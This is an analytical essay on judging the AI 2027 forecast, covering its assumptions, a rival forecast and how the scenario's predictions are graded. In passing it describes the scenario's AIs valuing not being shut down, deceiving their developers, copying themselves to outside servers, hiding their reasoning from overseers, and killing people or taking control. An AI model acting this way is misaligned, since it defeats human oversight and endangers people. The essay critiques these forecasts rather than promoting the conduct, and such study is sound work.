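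The history of *The Limits to Growth* complicates Albright's advice to trust sustained trends. Its standard run followed the trends and did well for thirty years, but its main claim was that ecological collapse would break them. Similarly, a long record of steady improvement in computing supports a forecast that the improvement will continue, but gives much less support to a forecast that a new process, such as AI that improves itself, will change the rate. *AI 2027* contains both kinds of forecast, and a good score on the first should not carry over to the second.

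The evaluators also disagreed about whether to make allowances for wrong assumptions. Albright's experts marked a missing technology as a miss even if governments had refused to pay for it, whereas Hausfather and colleagues corrected for emissions that the modellers had guessed wrongly. The right choice depends on what the reader wants to use the forecast for. Knowing that the physics was sound helps a scientist choose a model for the next projection, but it is of little use to an engineer who has already built a sea wall for a temperature that was never reached. An author who wants a forecast corrected for wrong inputs should have to say which inputs were guesses before the results come in, and accept the same correction when a lucky guess made the forecast look better than it was.

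## Which assumptions AI 2027 depends on

A reader can test whether a forecast depends on a claim by deleting or reversing the claim and checking whether the main conclusion still holds. RAND's planners applied a similar test to the US Army's plans. For *AI 2027*, the result depends on which conclusion is tested. Readers draw at least three: that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2027, that it will arrive soon after AI automates coding, whenever that happens, and that humans will lose control of it by default. If superintelligence arrived in 2032, the first conclusion would be false, but the other two could still be true.

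### What the authors tried to get right

In an AXRP interview released in August 2026, Lifland gave the AIs' exact goals as an example of a detail the authors knew was unlikely, unlike the high-level points they tried to get right. In the story, the AIs come to value knowledge, influence, not being shut down and other things that help with almost any goal for their own sake. An AI that cared only about getting high ratings would also have goals its developers never intended and much the same reason to deceive them.

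Lifland was equally unconcerned about which safety techniques OpenBrain tries in which month. The authors also hadn't thought much about why the AI waits more than two years after becoming superintelligent before it kills anyone. He thinks humans have already lost by about the end of 2027 in the scenario.

OpenBrain's clear lead over its American rivals is harder to classify. AI 2027 includes it because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when writing began in early 2024. The race had tightened by publication, but changing the lead would have meant rewriting much of the story. Lifland now expects a close race, which would probably narrow the gap between companies' internal systems and what the public can see. It might also make the companies more reckless and make it harder for any one of them to seize power. The lead therefore has little effect on when superintelligence arrives, but it could greatly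 affect who controls it.

*AI 2027* names substitutes for one of the techniques in its story. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI stops reasoning in written English and starts passing itself long lists of numbers, which can carry over 1,000 times more information per step but which people cannot read. If companies don't adopt this method, *AI 2027* says, AIs might reason in an efficient artificial language, or in English that training has taught them to make look harmless. But if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, it says, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The lists of numbers are therefore an illustrative detail, but the story comes close to depending on humans being unable to check the AIs' reasoning.

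That passage deserves more weight than the interview because the authors published it in April 2025, two years before the event it describes. An author who decides which claims are central after some predictions have already failed can be tempted to dismiss the failed ones as details.

### The removal test

The table applies the test to eight claims. "Date" means superintelligence by the end of 2027, "takeoff" means a fast takeoff whenever it starts, and "control" means that humans lose control by default.

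| Claim | What depends on it | Substitute | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing | Date | Faster progress in algorithms | Companies cut spending or cannot get chips before AI automates coding |
| AI completes longer and longer tasks alone | Date | Managers split long projects into short tasks | Time horizons stop growing, or AI with a long one still fails at real jobs |
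| AI automates coding | Date, and the start of takeoff | In part, AI that is better at choosing experiments | Leading companies still cannot do without human programmers |
| Automated research speeds up further research | Date, takeoff | More computing power, but this works more slowly | AI does most of the research, yet each advance takes longer than the last |
| Superhuman research leads to general superintelligence | Date, takeoff, and control in part | For control, AI that is superhuman only at research, hacking and persuasion | AI excels at AI research but improves slowly at skills that need practice in the real world |
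| Current training produces misaligned goals | Control | None for a takeover by AI, though a few people could seize power with aligned AI | Developers find a reliable way to check an AI's goals, and the goals are the intended ones |
| Companies and states race | Control, and the date if a deal would stop development | Overconfidence among developers | Leading developers slow down at real cost to themselves, and their rivals do too |
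| AI kills people with a bioweapon | None of the three | Many | Strong defences against disease, which would rule out only this method |

*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, an early post on the forum GreaterWrong, similarly separates "core disagreements" from "minor details". Its author doubts that Agent-2 could copy itself onto outside servers unnoticed, but adds that this hardly affects the scenario. One core disagreement is with the scenario's claim that AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, because in the author's experience software companies lose more time deciding what to build than building it. The author also suggests that instead of using a bioweapon, the AI could destroy the nuclear submarines, talk people into leaving the most valuable land, and then ignore them.

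Under that substitute, humans lose control but survive. Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Extinction is therefore a fourth conclusion, which needs an extra assumption about how the AI would treat people who no longer threatened it.

**Superintelligence by the end of 2027** depends on the most claims. The first five in the table must all hold on schedule. A co-author, replying to Lunt, called the story roughly an 80th-percentile forecast for speed, which leaves about a 20% chance of faster development.

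**A fast takeoff** depends on fewer of these assumptions. The takeoff forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* assumed no new chips after AI automates coding. For each milestone, it estimated how long humans alone would need to reach the next one, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. If humans would need three years and AI makes research five times faster, the step takes 3/5 of a year, or about seven months. An end to growth in computing power in 2026 would have seriously undermined the forecast of the date but would not have changed this calculation.

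The calculation does depend on how strongly research feeds on itself. In the group's newer model, the main driver of a fast takeoff is *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Coding matters less, because a company with unlimited programmers still has a limited number of chips to run experiments on. Two numbers decide what happens. Each tenfold improvement in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10ᴹ, through better taste. The next tenfold improvement requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by a factor of 10ᵝ, because the easy discoveries have gone. It follows that

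time for the next tenfold improvement = time for the last one × 10^(β − M)

Suppose β is 1 and the first tenfold improvement takes six months. If M is 1.3, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks, and the whole series would fit into a year if nothing else intervened. If M is 0.7, the next takes a year and the one after that two years. AI would be doing all the research in both cases, so automating research is not enough for a fast takeoff unless M is also larger than β. M depends mainly on how quickly AI gains research taste, which Lifland said almost nobody has publicly studied.

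He also thinks an earlier takeoff is likely to be faster. If companies automate coding soon, they will have done it with relatively little computing power and few new algorithms, which suggests that the remaining steps will also need little of either. A late start is therefore some evidence against a fast takeoff, but it doesn't rule one out.

**Loss of control by default** depends on AIs having the wrong goals and enough ability to act on them, and on people continuing to hand over power despite the warning signs. It does not depend on any particular date. A slow takeoff would make it less likely by giving people more time to notice the problem, but would not rule it out.

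*AI 2027* applies the removal test to racing in its slowdown ending, where OpenBrain pauses for a few months and humans stay in control. It has no ending in which alignment takes much longer than a few months to solve, because attempts to write one required political assumptions too demanding to seem realistic. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario by the same authors, makes those assumptions. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the US and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. The scenario is not evidence that such a deal would hold, but reversing the race changes both the date and the outcome, so both depend on the assumption of racing.

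### How one number can decide a forecast

A forecast can have the right assumptions and still fail because one number in them is wrong. That happened to *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which was the leading forecast of AGI in the early 2020s. It put AGI in about the 2050s, which now looks much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, looked for the error.

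Cotra estimated how many calculations it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons with biology such as the computing done by a human brain. She also estimated how fast companies' *effective compute* would grow, meaning their computing power multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. Her forecast date for AGI is when effective compute reaches the amount needed for training. Alexander thinks the method held up well, and that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

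Some simplified arithmetic shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to be crossed as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion:

- At 3.6-fold growth a year, crossing it takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years.
- Correcting only the algorithms raises growth to 3.6 × 3.0/1.3, or about 8.3-fold, and the crossing takes 13 years.
- Correcting everything gives 10.7-fold growth and 12 years.

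One number accounts for nearly all of the difference, whereas needing ten times as many calculations for AGI as Cotra thought would add less than two years, even at her slower growth rate. Yet many critics attacked the strange biological comparisons, one of which counted all the computing done by animal brains over the course of evolution. A blogger called Nostalgebraist came closer to identifying the important number by arguing that the model depended on one or two parameters, but he focused mainly on Moore's Law, the trend towards cheaper computing, and mentioned algorithms only briefly.

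Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her figure for algorithmic progress came mostly from one study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. She entered it as a single value instead of a range, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that choices like this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. When John Crox put corrected figures into a related model by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The corrected growth rates are measured, but the 2030 forecast has not yet been tested.

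The timelines model published with *AI 2027* depends just as much on how much less time each doubling of AI's time horizon takes than the one before. Lifland told AXRP that in the original model he made each doubling take about 90% as long as the last because that seemed roughly reasonable. He gave 45% weight to this acceleration and 45% to no acceleration.

Suppose that the time horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes four months, and automating coding requires a time horizon of 10,000 hours. If every doubling takes four months, AI reaches that horizon in 53 months. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, AI reaches it in 30 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. If each takes 99% as long, AI reaches it in 50 months, almost the same as with no acceleration. People also disagree about how long a time horizon automating coding requires. Lowering the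 requirement to 100 hours brings the date forward by 27 months with constant doubling times, but by only 10 months if each doubling takes 90% as long as the last.

Past data cannot settle whether the trend will stay exponential or accelerate. Lifland expects acceleration mainly because AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a steady exponential trend never reaches infinity. He admits that the trend so far has little effect on this belief. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone with other intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045 instead of 2027, Lifland called the problem unavoidable for now. The claim that time horizons will lengthen is therefore well supported, but the date depends largely on a judgement about how fast they will lengthen.

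### The rival forecast

The removal test identifies the claims that matter but cannot show whether they are true. To judge that, a reader needs a specific rival view to compare them with. The best-known one is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published two weeks after *AI 2027*. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan answers the question of how soon AI will transform society with "Over decades."

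Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe many steps between a more capable AI model and any effect on society. Companies have to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step can only happen so fast. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

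*AI as Normal Technology* rejects the claim that self-improving AI will lead to superintelligence, arguing that the main obstacles lie outside the AI and better technical design cannot remove them. It also argues that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, which would make misaligned goals much less dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both points. It says the biggest disagreement is that it expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues that advanced AI could also manage its own adoption, for example by doing the work of the IT department a company would otherwise have to hire, but he considers regulation a very strong counterargument.

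The normal-technology view is harder to refute than *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its core almost tautological to those who share it, and describe it as "as much a prescription as a prediction". They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they hold that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the view. This position is consistent, but it rules out most month-to-month evidence as a test of the view.

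*AI as Normal Technology* does make some predictions that could prove wrong, however. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In November 2025 they signed a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to the statement, the normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans at virtually everything.

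| Observation | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI outscores experts on most existing benchmarks by 2028 | Possible | Possible |
| AI still sometimes fails to book a simple flight at the end of 2029 | Possible | Possible |
| AI fully automates AI research | Progress then accelerates dramatically | Outside obstacles still limit progress |
| AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections | Expected by the time of superintelligence | Not expected |
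| Strong AGI is in use by late 2035 | More likely than not | Their view has failed |

The middle column describes the authors' beliefs, which allow for more outcomes than their story does. When they signed the joint statement with the other side, their medians for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so they could agree that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029. In the story, the world is unrecognisable by then. An ordinary early 2029 would therefore refute the story's date but be consistent with the joint statement.

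### Choosing questions that would change minds

The statement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Part of the explanation is that both sides expect only limited speedups while humans still do some of the research. Suppose AI does 70% of a project's work instantly and people do the other 30% at their old pace. The project then takes 30% as long, so it is about 3.3 times faster, however capable the AI is. If people did only 1% of the work, it could be 100 times faster. The two forecasts diverge most over what happens once humans do none of the research, so years of partial automation can pass without giving either side much reason to change its mind.

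A simple formula helps in choosing what to watch. Let *p* be a reader's credence in one forecast, with the rest on its rival, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that the two forecasts give to a "yes". On average, learning the answer will move the reader's credence by

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × |*a* − *b*|

For a reader who starts at 50%, that is half the gap between the two chances. The figures in these examples are invented:

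| Question | *AI 2027* view | Normal-technology view | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI top most current benchmarks by 2028? | 95% | 85% | 5 points |
| A year after AI takes over a company's research, are its algorithms improving at least five times faster than before? | 60% | 10% | 25 points |
| Is strong AGI in use by late 2035? | 70% | 2% | 34 points |
| Does an AI seize control of a data centre next year? | 2% | 0.1% | 1 point |

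The answer to the data-centre question will almost certainly be no, which would barely change the reader's probability, although a yes would raise it from 50% to 95%. The question about strong AGI has the largest average effect, but its answer could come too late for anybody who has to decide something before 2035. The question about research speed is more useful because its answer could come years earlier.

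The two sides also have to agree beforehand on what a result would mean. *AI 2027* treats scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real jobs, so a perfect score would not change their minds. Measuring the speed of research directly avoids that dispute, but it clearly distinguishes the two forecasts only once AI does nearly all of the work, because both predict a modest speed-up before then.

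## Grading AI scenarios claim by claim

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They concluded that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed on the quantitative predictions, and that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. The 65% is a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the scenario's speed, so 1 means on schedule.

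To produce it, they had to decide which sentences counted as predictions, what evidence would settle each one, how to put a test score and a company's valuation on the same scale, and how much weight to give each result. The methods they tried gave overall figures from 58% to 84%.

### Turning a prediction into a multiplier

The worst miss among the test scores was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the best actual score at 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The simplest way to get a multiplier is to divide the actual gain by the predicted one:

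(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

On that calculation, AI made about a fifth of the predicted progress. But another assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), credited the same model with 80%, which would raise the multiplier to 0.62. The scores probably differ because companies often publish a standard score and a higher one obtained with extra computing power, and *AI 2027* did not specify which it meant.

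The starting point matters just as much. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the record had recently jumped from 55% to about 72% with OpenAI's o3 model. A score of 74.5% achieves 65% of the predicted gain if measured from 55%. When the starting point comes just after a jump, the predicted gain to divide by is small, so a difference of a few points can change the multiplier a lot.

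Other predictions are easier to score by time. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did not reach that figure until October. Progress that was predicted to take two months took six, which gives a multiplier of 0.33. Lifland later put the valuation grade at 44%. The predicted period is so short that counting to late June instead of early June would account for the difference.

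For time horizons, the graders also had to choose which prediction to grade, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. METR's measurements were moving at 1.04 times the pace that the authors' April 2025 model implied for a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The model should be judged by the 1.04 figure, but readers in April 2025 could see only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the authors told them.

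Being on pace at the end of 2025 was also weak evidence about the following year. The April 2025 model's trajectory reaches an 80%-success time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In October, Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his own forecast of six hours seemed on track. If he is right, the trajectory will be 20 times too high. A multiplier based on time might still look good, because the predicted curve is so steep by then. If the predicted horizon were doubling every month, a 20-fold shortfall would be a delay of just over four months.

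### How the weights decide the verdict

Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted their 15 numerical predictions into categories, scored each category and combined the scores, which gave 58 to 66%, depending on how they averaged. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. A mean of 75% over 15 predictions is a total of 11.25. If the seven predictions about computing power had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged only (11.25 − 7) / 8, or 53%. Forecasters can therefore unintentionally raise a scenario's later score by making many predictions about what is easiest to predict.

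The graders preferred the category figure because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about how capable it would make AI. This is a good reason, and it led them to report the less favorable figure as their main result.

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, thought even 65% was too generous. He argued that the most important part of the forecast was uplift in AI software research, and that its grade was only 17%. Benchmarks and data centres had pulled up the average. The overall score depends on how much weight uplift receives. If everything else averaged 75%, the overall score would be 63% with uplift given a fifth of the weight, 46% with half, and 29% with four-fifths.

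Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleading. When he and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, they overestimated how much AI was already helping. By the end of 2025, they thought uplift had only just reached the level they had assumed for the start of the story. It had risen about as fast as predicted, but from a lower starting point.

Both men could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the authors believed in April 2025 that uplift was 1.2 and predicted it would reach 1.5 by the end of the year. At year's end they estimate 1.25, and they now think the April figure was really 1.0. Measured from the original April estimate, uplift rose by 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.3, a multiplier of 17%. Measured from the corrected estimate, it rose by 0.25, a multiplier of 83%.

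The two multipliers imply very different delays. If uplift were growing at 17% of the predicted rate, actual progress would fall further behind the scenario every month. If the whole line has only shifted down, progress is most of a year late and the delay will grow slowly. Kokotajlo's reply is a good argument against expecting the delay to keep growing quickly, but it doesn't make the original prediction correct, because that prediction covered the level of uplift as well as its growth.

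Lifland acknowledged that all of these uplift figures are educated guesses. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used a METR estimate to calculate how much AI was speeding up AI progress, and found it five months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Within a year, the claim that Newman weighted most heavily had gone from the worst grade to one of the best.

### From 65% to 90%

The overall grade rose during 2026. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading in which they put the pace at about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

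Some of the rise reflects real events. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly its latest monthly revenue times twelve, was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the story. Todd reports that Anthropic's was about $65 billion by September 2026, while *AI 2027* had forecast $38 billion for the largest company. Valuations had been well behind, but within a few months of the February grading, Lifland thought they were about on trend.

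In August the authors also dropped older predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the average. That makes sense for estimating how fast AI is progressing now, but the miss still counts when judging the forecast. Because the graded predictions changed, the February and August figures are not directly comparable.

Their biggest error in August was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which had not changed. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but a grader who replaces measures only after a miss will inflate the score.

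The authors also use the multiplier to forecast. The story's takeoff lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, those figures become 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. At 75%, with no such adjustment, the takeoff would begin in about August 2027.

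This arithmetic assumes that reality is following the story's path at a different speed. It converts every shortfall into a delay, so no multiplier above zero can contradict the story. It also cannot score an event that may never happen. In the story, for example, China has begun to merge its AI companies' research by mid-2026. In August 2026 the authors saw no sign of this and called that part of the story a miss, which cannot be expressed as a percentage of speed.

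### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers its sections on 2022 to 2024. The evaluator found 35 predictions and judged 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024.

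The evaluator also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Multiplying difficulty by correctness (0, 1 or 2) gives a combined score. A forecaster who gets every difficulty-1 prediction right averages 2, while one who gets a quarter of difficulty-5 predictions right averages 2.5. This rewards risky predictions, which Popper favored. The weakness is that the evaluator rated difficulty in 2025, when it was hard to remember how surprising chatbots would have seemed in 2021.

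The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The evaluator also had an AI model, o3-mini, repeat the work. It extracted 29 predictions, and the evaluator accepted 23 of them, including two that the evaluator had missed. The model's correctness scores differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of that difference arose because the model could not search the web, but deciding what to list as a prediction is also partly a matter of judgement.

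People also grade the same claim differently. The evaluator ranked Kokotajlo's claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among his most impressive. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, listed it among the things that did not happen, because companies did train some bigger models that year. She credited him with foreseeing American restrictions on selling chips to China, though a strict grader would mark that wrong because he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

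Kokotajlo foresaw, with approximately the right dates, that language models would go from predicting text to chatting, then to reasoning in notes to themselves, and then to working as agents. But he expected too many new chip factories, and thought agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy. He told Collier that his chip predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge properly.

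His largest miss was predicting that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps. He said that he had "basically missed this", but later in the interview thought the effect might have been as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. That prediction cannot count for or against him unless someone specifies how to measure propaganda.

When asked how much this record should raise confidence in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He noted that the later story covers fewer years but more technological change. The record also reflects a selection effect, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers are much more likely to hear about the scenario that turned out well.

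### Scorecards by outsiders

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, predicted AGI by 2027. A scorecard from around its second anniversary grades eight of its predictions:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026; computing power and algorithms improve at the stated rates; investment grows towards a trillion dollars |
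| Wrong | Freely downloadable models fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead |
| Open | AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027; the US government starts its own project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early | Runaway self-improvement in 2027–29; superintelligence and decisive military advantage in the 2030s |

Getting three of four settled predictions right is less impressive than it sounds, because the three mostly concern trends that were already under way in 2024. The claims that made the essay famous are all in the last two rows. The scorecard's author warns that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard tends to underrepresent strategic claims that may matter more.

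The "wrong" verdict depended heavily on interpretation. Chinese companies were releasing downloadable models three to six months behind the best American ones, so such models had clearly not faded. A commenter objected that the best models were still private. The scorer graded the claim as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024, arguing that the essay's case for guarding AI secrets required a lasting lead. The scorer also promised to reopen the question if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models. More graders should publish the conditions under which they would reconsider a verdict.

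An earlier evaluation, from March 2026, called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. But according to figures Todd cites, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July. If Aschenbrenner meant the industry's total, his prediction came true roughly on time, and it was marked as a miss because revenue was growing fast and the evaluation came three months before the prediction was due.

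An independent tracker of *AI 2027*, run by a consultant in Hamburg, follows 53 predictions. AI agents gather evidence every week and the consultant approves each change of status. In spring 2026 the totals were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline figure is that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. On the same evidence, the figure rises to 61% if we leave out the predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% if we also leave out the "emerging" ones.

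None of the tracker's six statuses means "wrong", so a prediction that fails can only be marked "behind". Like the pace multiplier, the tracker therefore counts failure as lateness. This problem doesn't affect its most interesting finding, which is about the order of events. Several predictions about security came true early, while many about capabilities ran late. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own about a year before Agent-2 gains similar skills in the story. An average speed would hide this departure from the story's sequence.

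### Easy claims, vague claims and self-grading

Some of what *AI 2027* predicted for late 2025 was already true when it came out. In the scenario, for instance, OpenBrain writes a document of rules for its model and trains the model to follow them. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that this was already the case in April 2025 and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one." Such passages help readers follow the story, but counting them as successes would inflate the scenario's score.

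Vague wording also makes claims hard to grade. The story describes models as "frequently updated" by late 2025, and the graders counted this as correct because companies were releasing versions more often. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog had taken the phrase to mean daily or weekly retraining, and would have given it a B or B-minus. Kokotajlo replied that the story does not introduce continual learning until early 2027. His reading is reasonable, but no one had settled on a reading in advance.

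Readers also noticed a more serious gap. Several passages graded as roughly correct describe Agent-1, yet one commenter calculated from the authors' graph that Agent-1 should have a time horizon between a week and a month, which no real model had reached. The graders were matching real models to the description of Agent-1 even though those models lacked its most measurable property. Another reader pointed out that companies were releasing their best models within about a month, whereas the story had led him to expect a much longer period of secret use. Lifland agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

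Self-grading makes such omissions more likely, even when the graders are honest. Lifland and Kokotajlo were strict about numbers and more lenient about prose. They excused the prediction that people would direct coding agents through workplace chat apps because its "spirit" was right. They had also claimed that 2025 would bring no AI outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They volunteered a possible counterexample, the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, but left it ungraded because users had partly provoked it and a footnote had excluded provoked behaviour.

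Outside graders can be more lenient than the forecasters themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027* called Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% on SWE-bench in September 2025 "remarkably close" to the story's target, while the forecasters called progress on that test surprisingly slow. No grader could do much to check the story's claims about AI's hidden goals because, as a commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post observed, calling a model "aligned" is a claim and not a measurement.

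### Compared with whom?

Whether a multiplier of 65% is a good score depends on what the authors expected and how other forecasters did. *AI 2027* depicted faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues recalled that the original timelines model had put the superhuman coder at December 2028, 44 months after publication, compared with 23 months in the story. Progress at a steady 23/44, or 52%, of the story's speed would have matched the model. This comparison is rough because progress need not be steady, but the authors should have expected a score below 100%.

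The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its own forecasts. Of its 69 year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right and 13 partly right, which gives a score of 57% if partly right forecasts get half credit. Scored the same way, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario gets 67% on 35 predictions that looked up to three years ahead. That is impressive, although some of those predictions, such as "The hype is building," are too vague to be good tests of forecasting.

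Forecasts are easier to compare when they predict the same thing. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Todd compared forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events).

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
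|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Revenue of OpenAI, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
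| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |

The SWE-bench miss looks less damning next to the survey, whose forecasters also overestimated that score. On revenue, *AI 2027* was much closer than they were, though its authors had a few more months of information. The survey also gave respondents an outdated revenue figure to start from. Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct starting figure and the fastest growth most of them had in mind, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

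Most of the other errors were in the opposite direction from those in *AI 2027*. If the forecasters in the last row made their estimate in August 2025, when Todd joined their panel, growth they expected to take 16 months took about eight, which gives a pace multiplier of 2. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

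Todd concludes that *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. For the scenario's overall pace, he relies on the 70 to 90% figure that its own authors calculated, so that part of his verdict is not independent. He compared revenue independently and found that the scenario was too cautious.

Todd also explains why so many forecasts were too slow. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. *AI 2027* assumed that it would continue and even accelerate. Much of its advantage over other forecasters may therefore come from one correct assumption, that the faster trend would last, which made many separate predictions look good. Simply extending the faster trend might have done about as well, but nobody in these comparisons scored that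 forecast.

Stated probabilities would have made *AI 2027*'s record easier to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made five predictions at about 80% and five at about 20%. If these probabilities are well calibrated, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true, so readers can check whether the predictions were overconfident. *AI 2027* gives no such numbers for most of its events, so readers can see that it predicted 85% on SWE-bench but can't tell how surprised its authors should be by the actual 74.5%.

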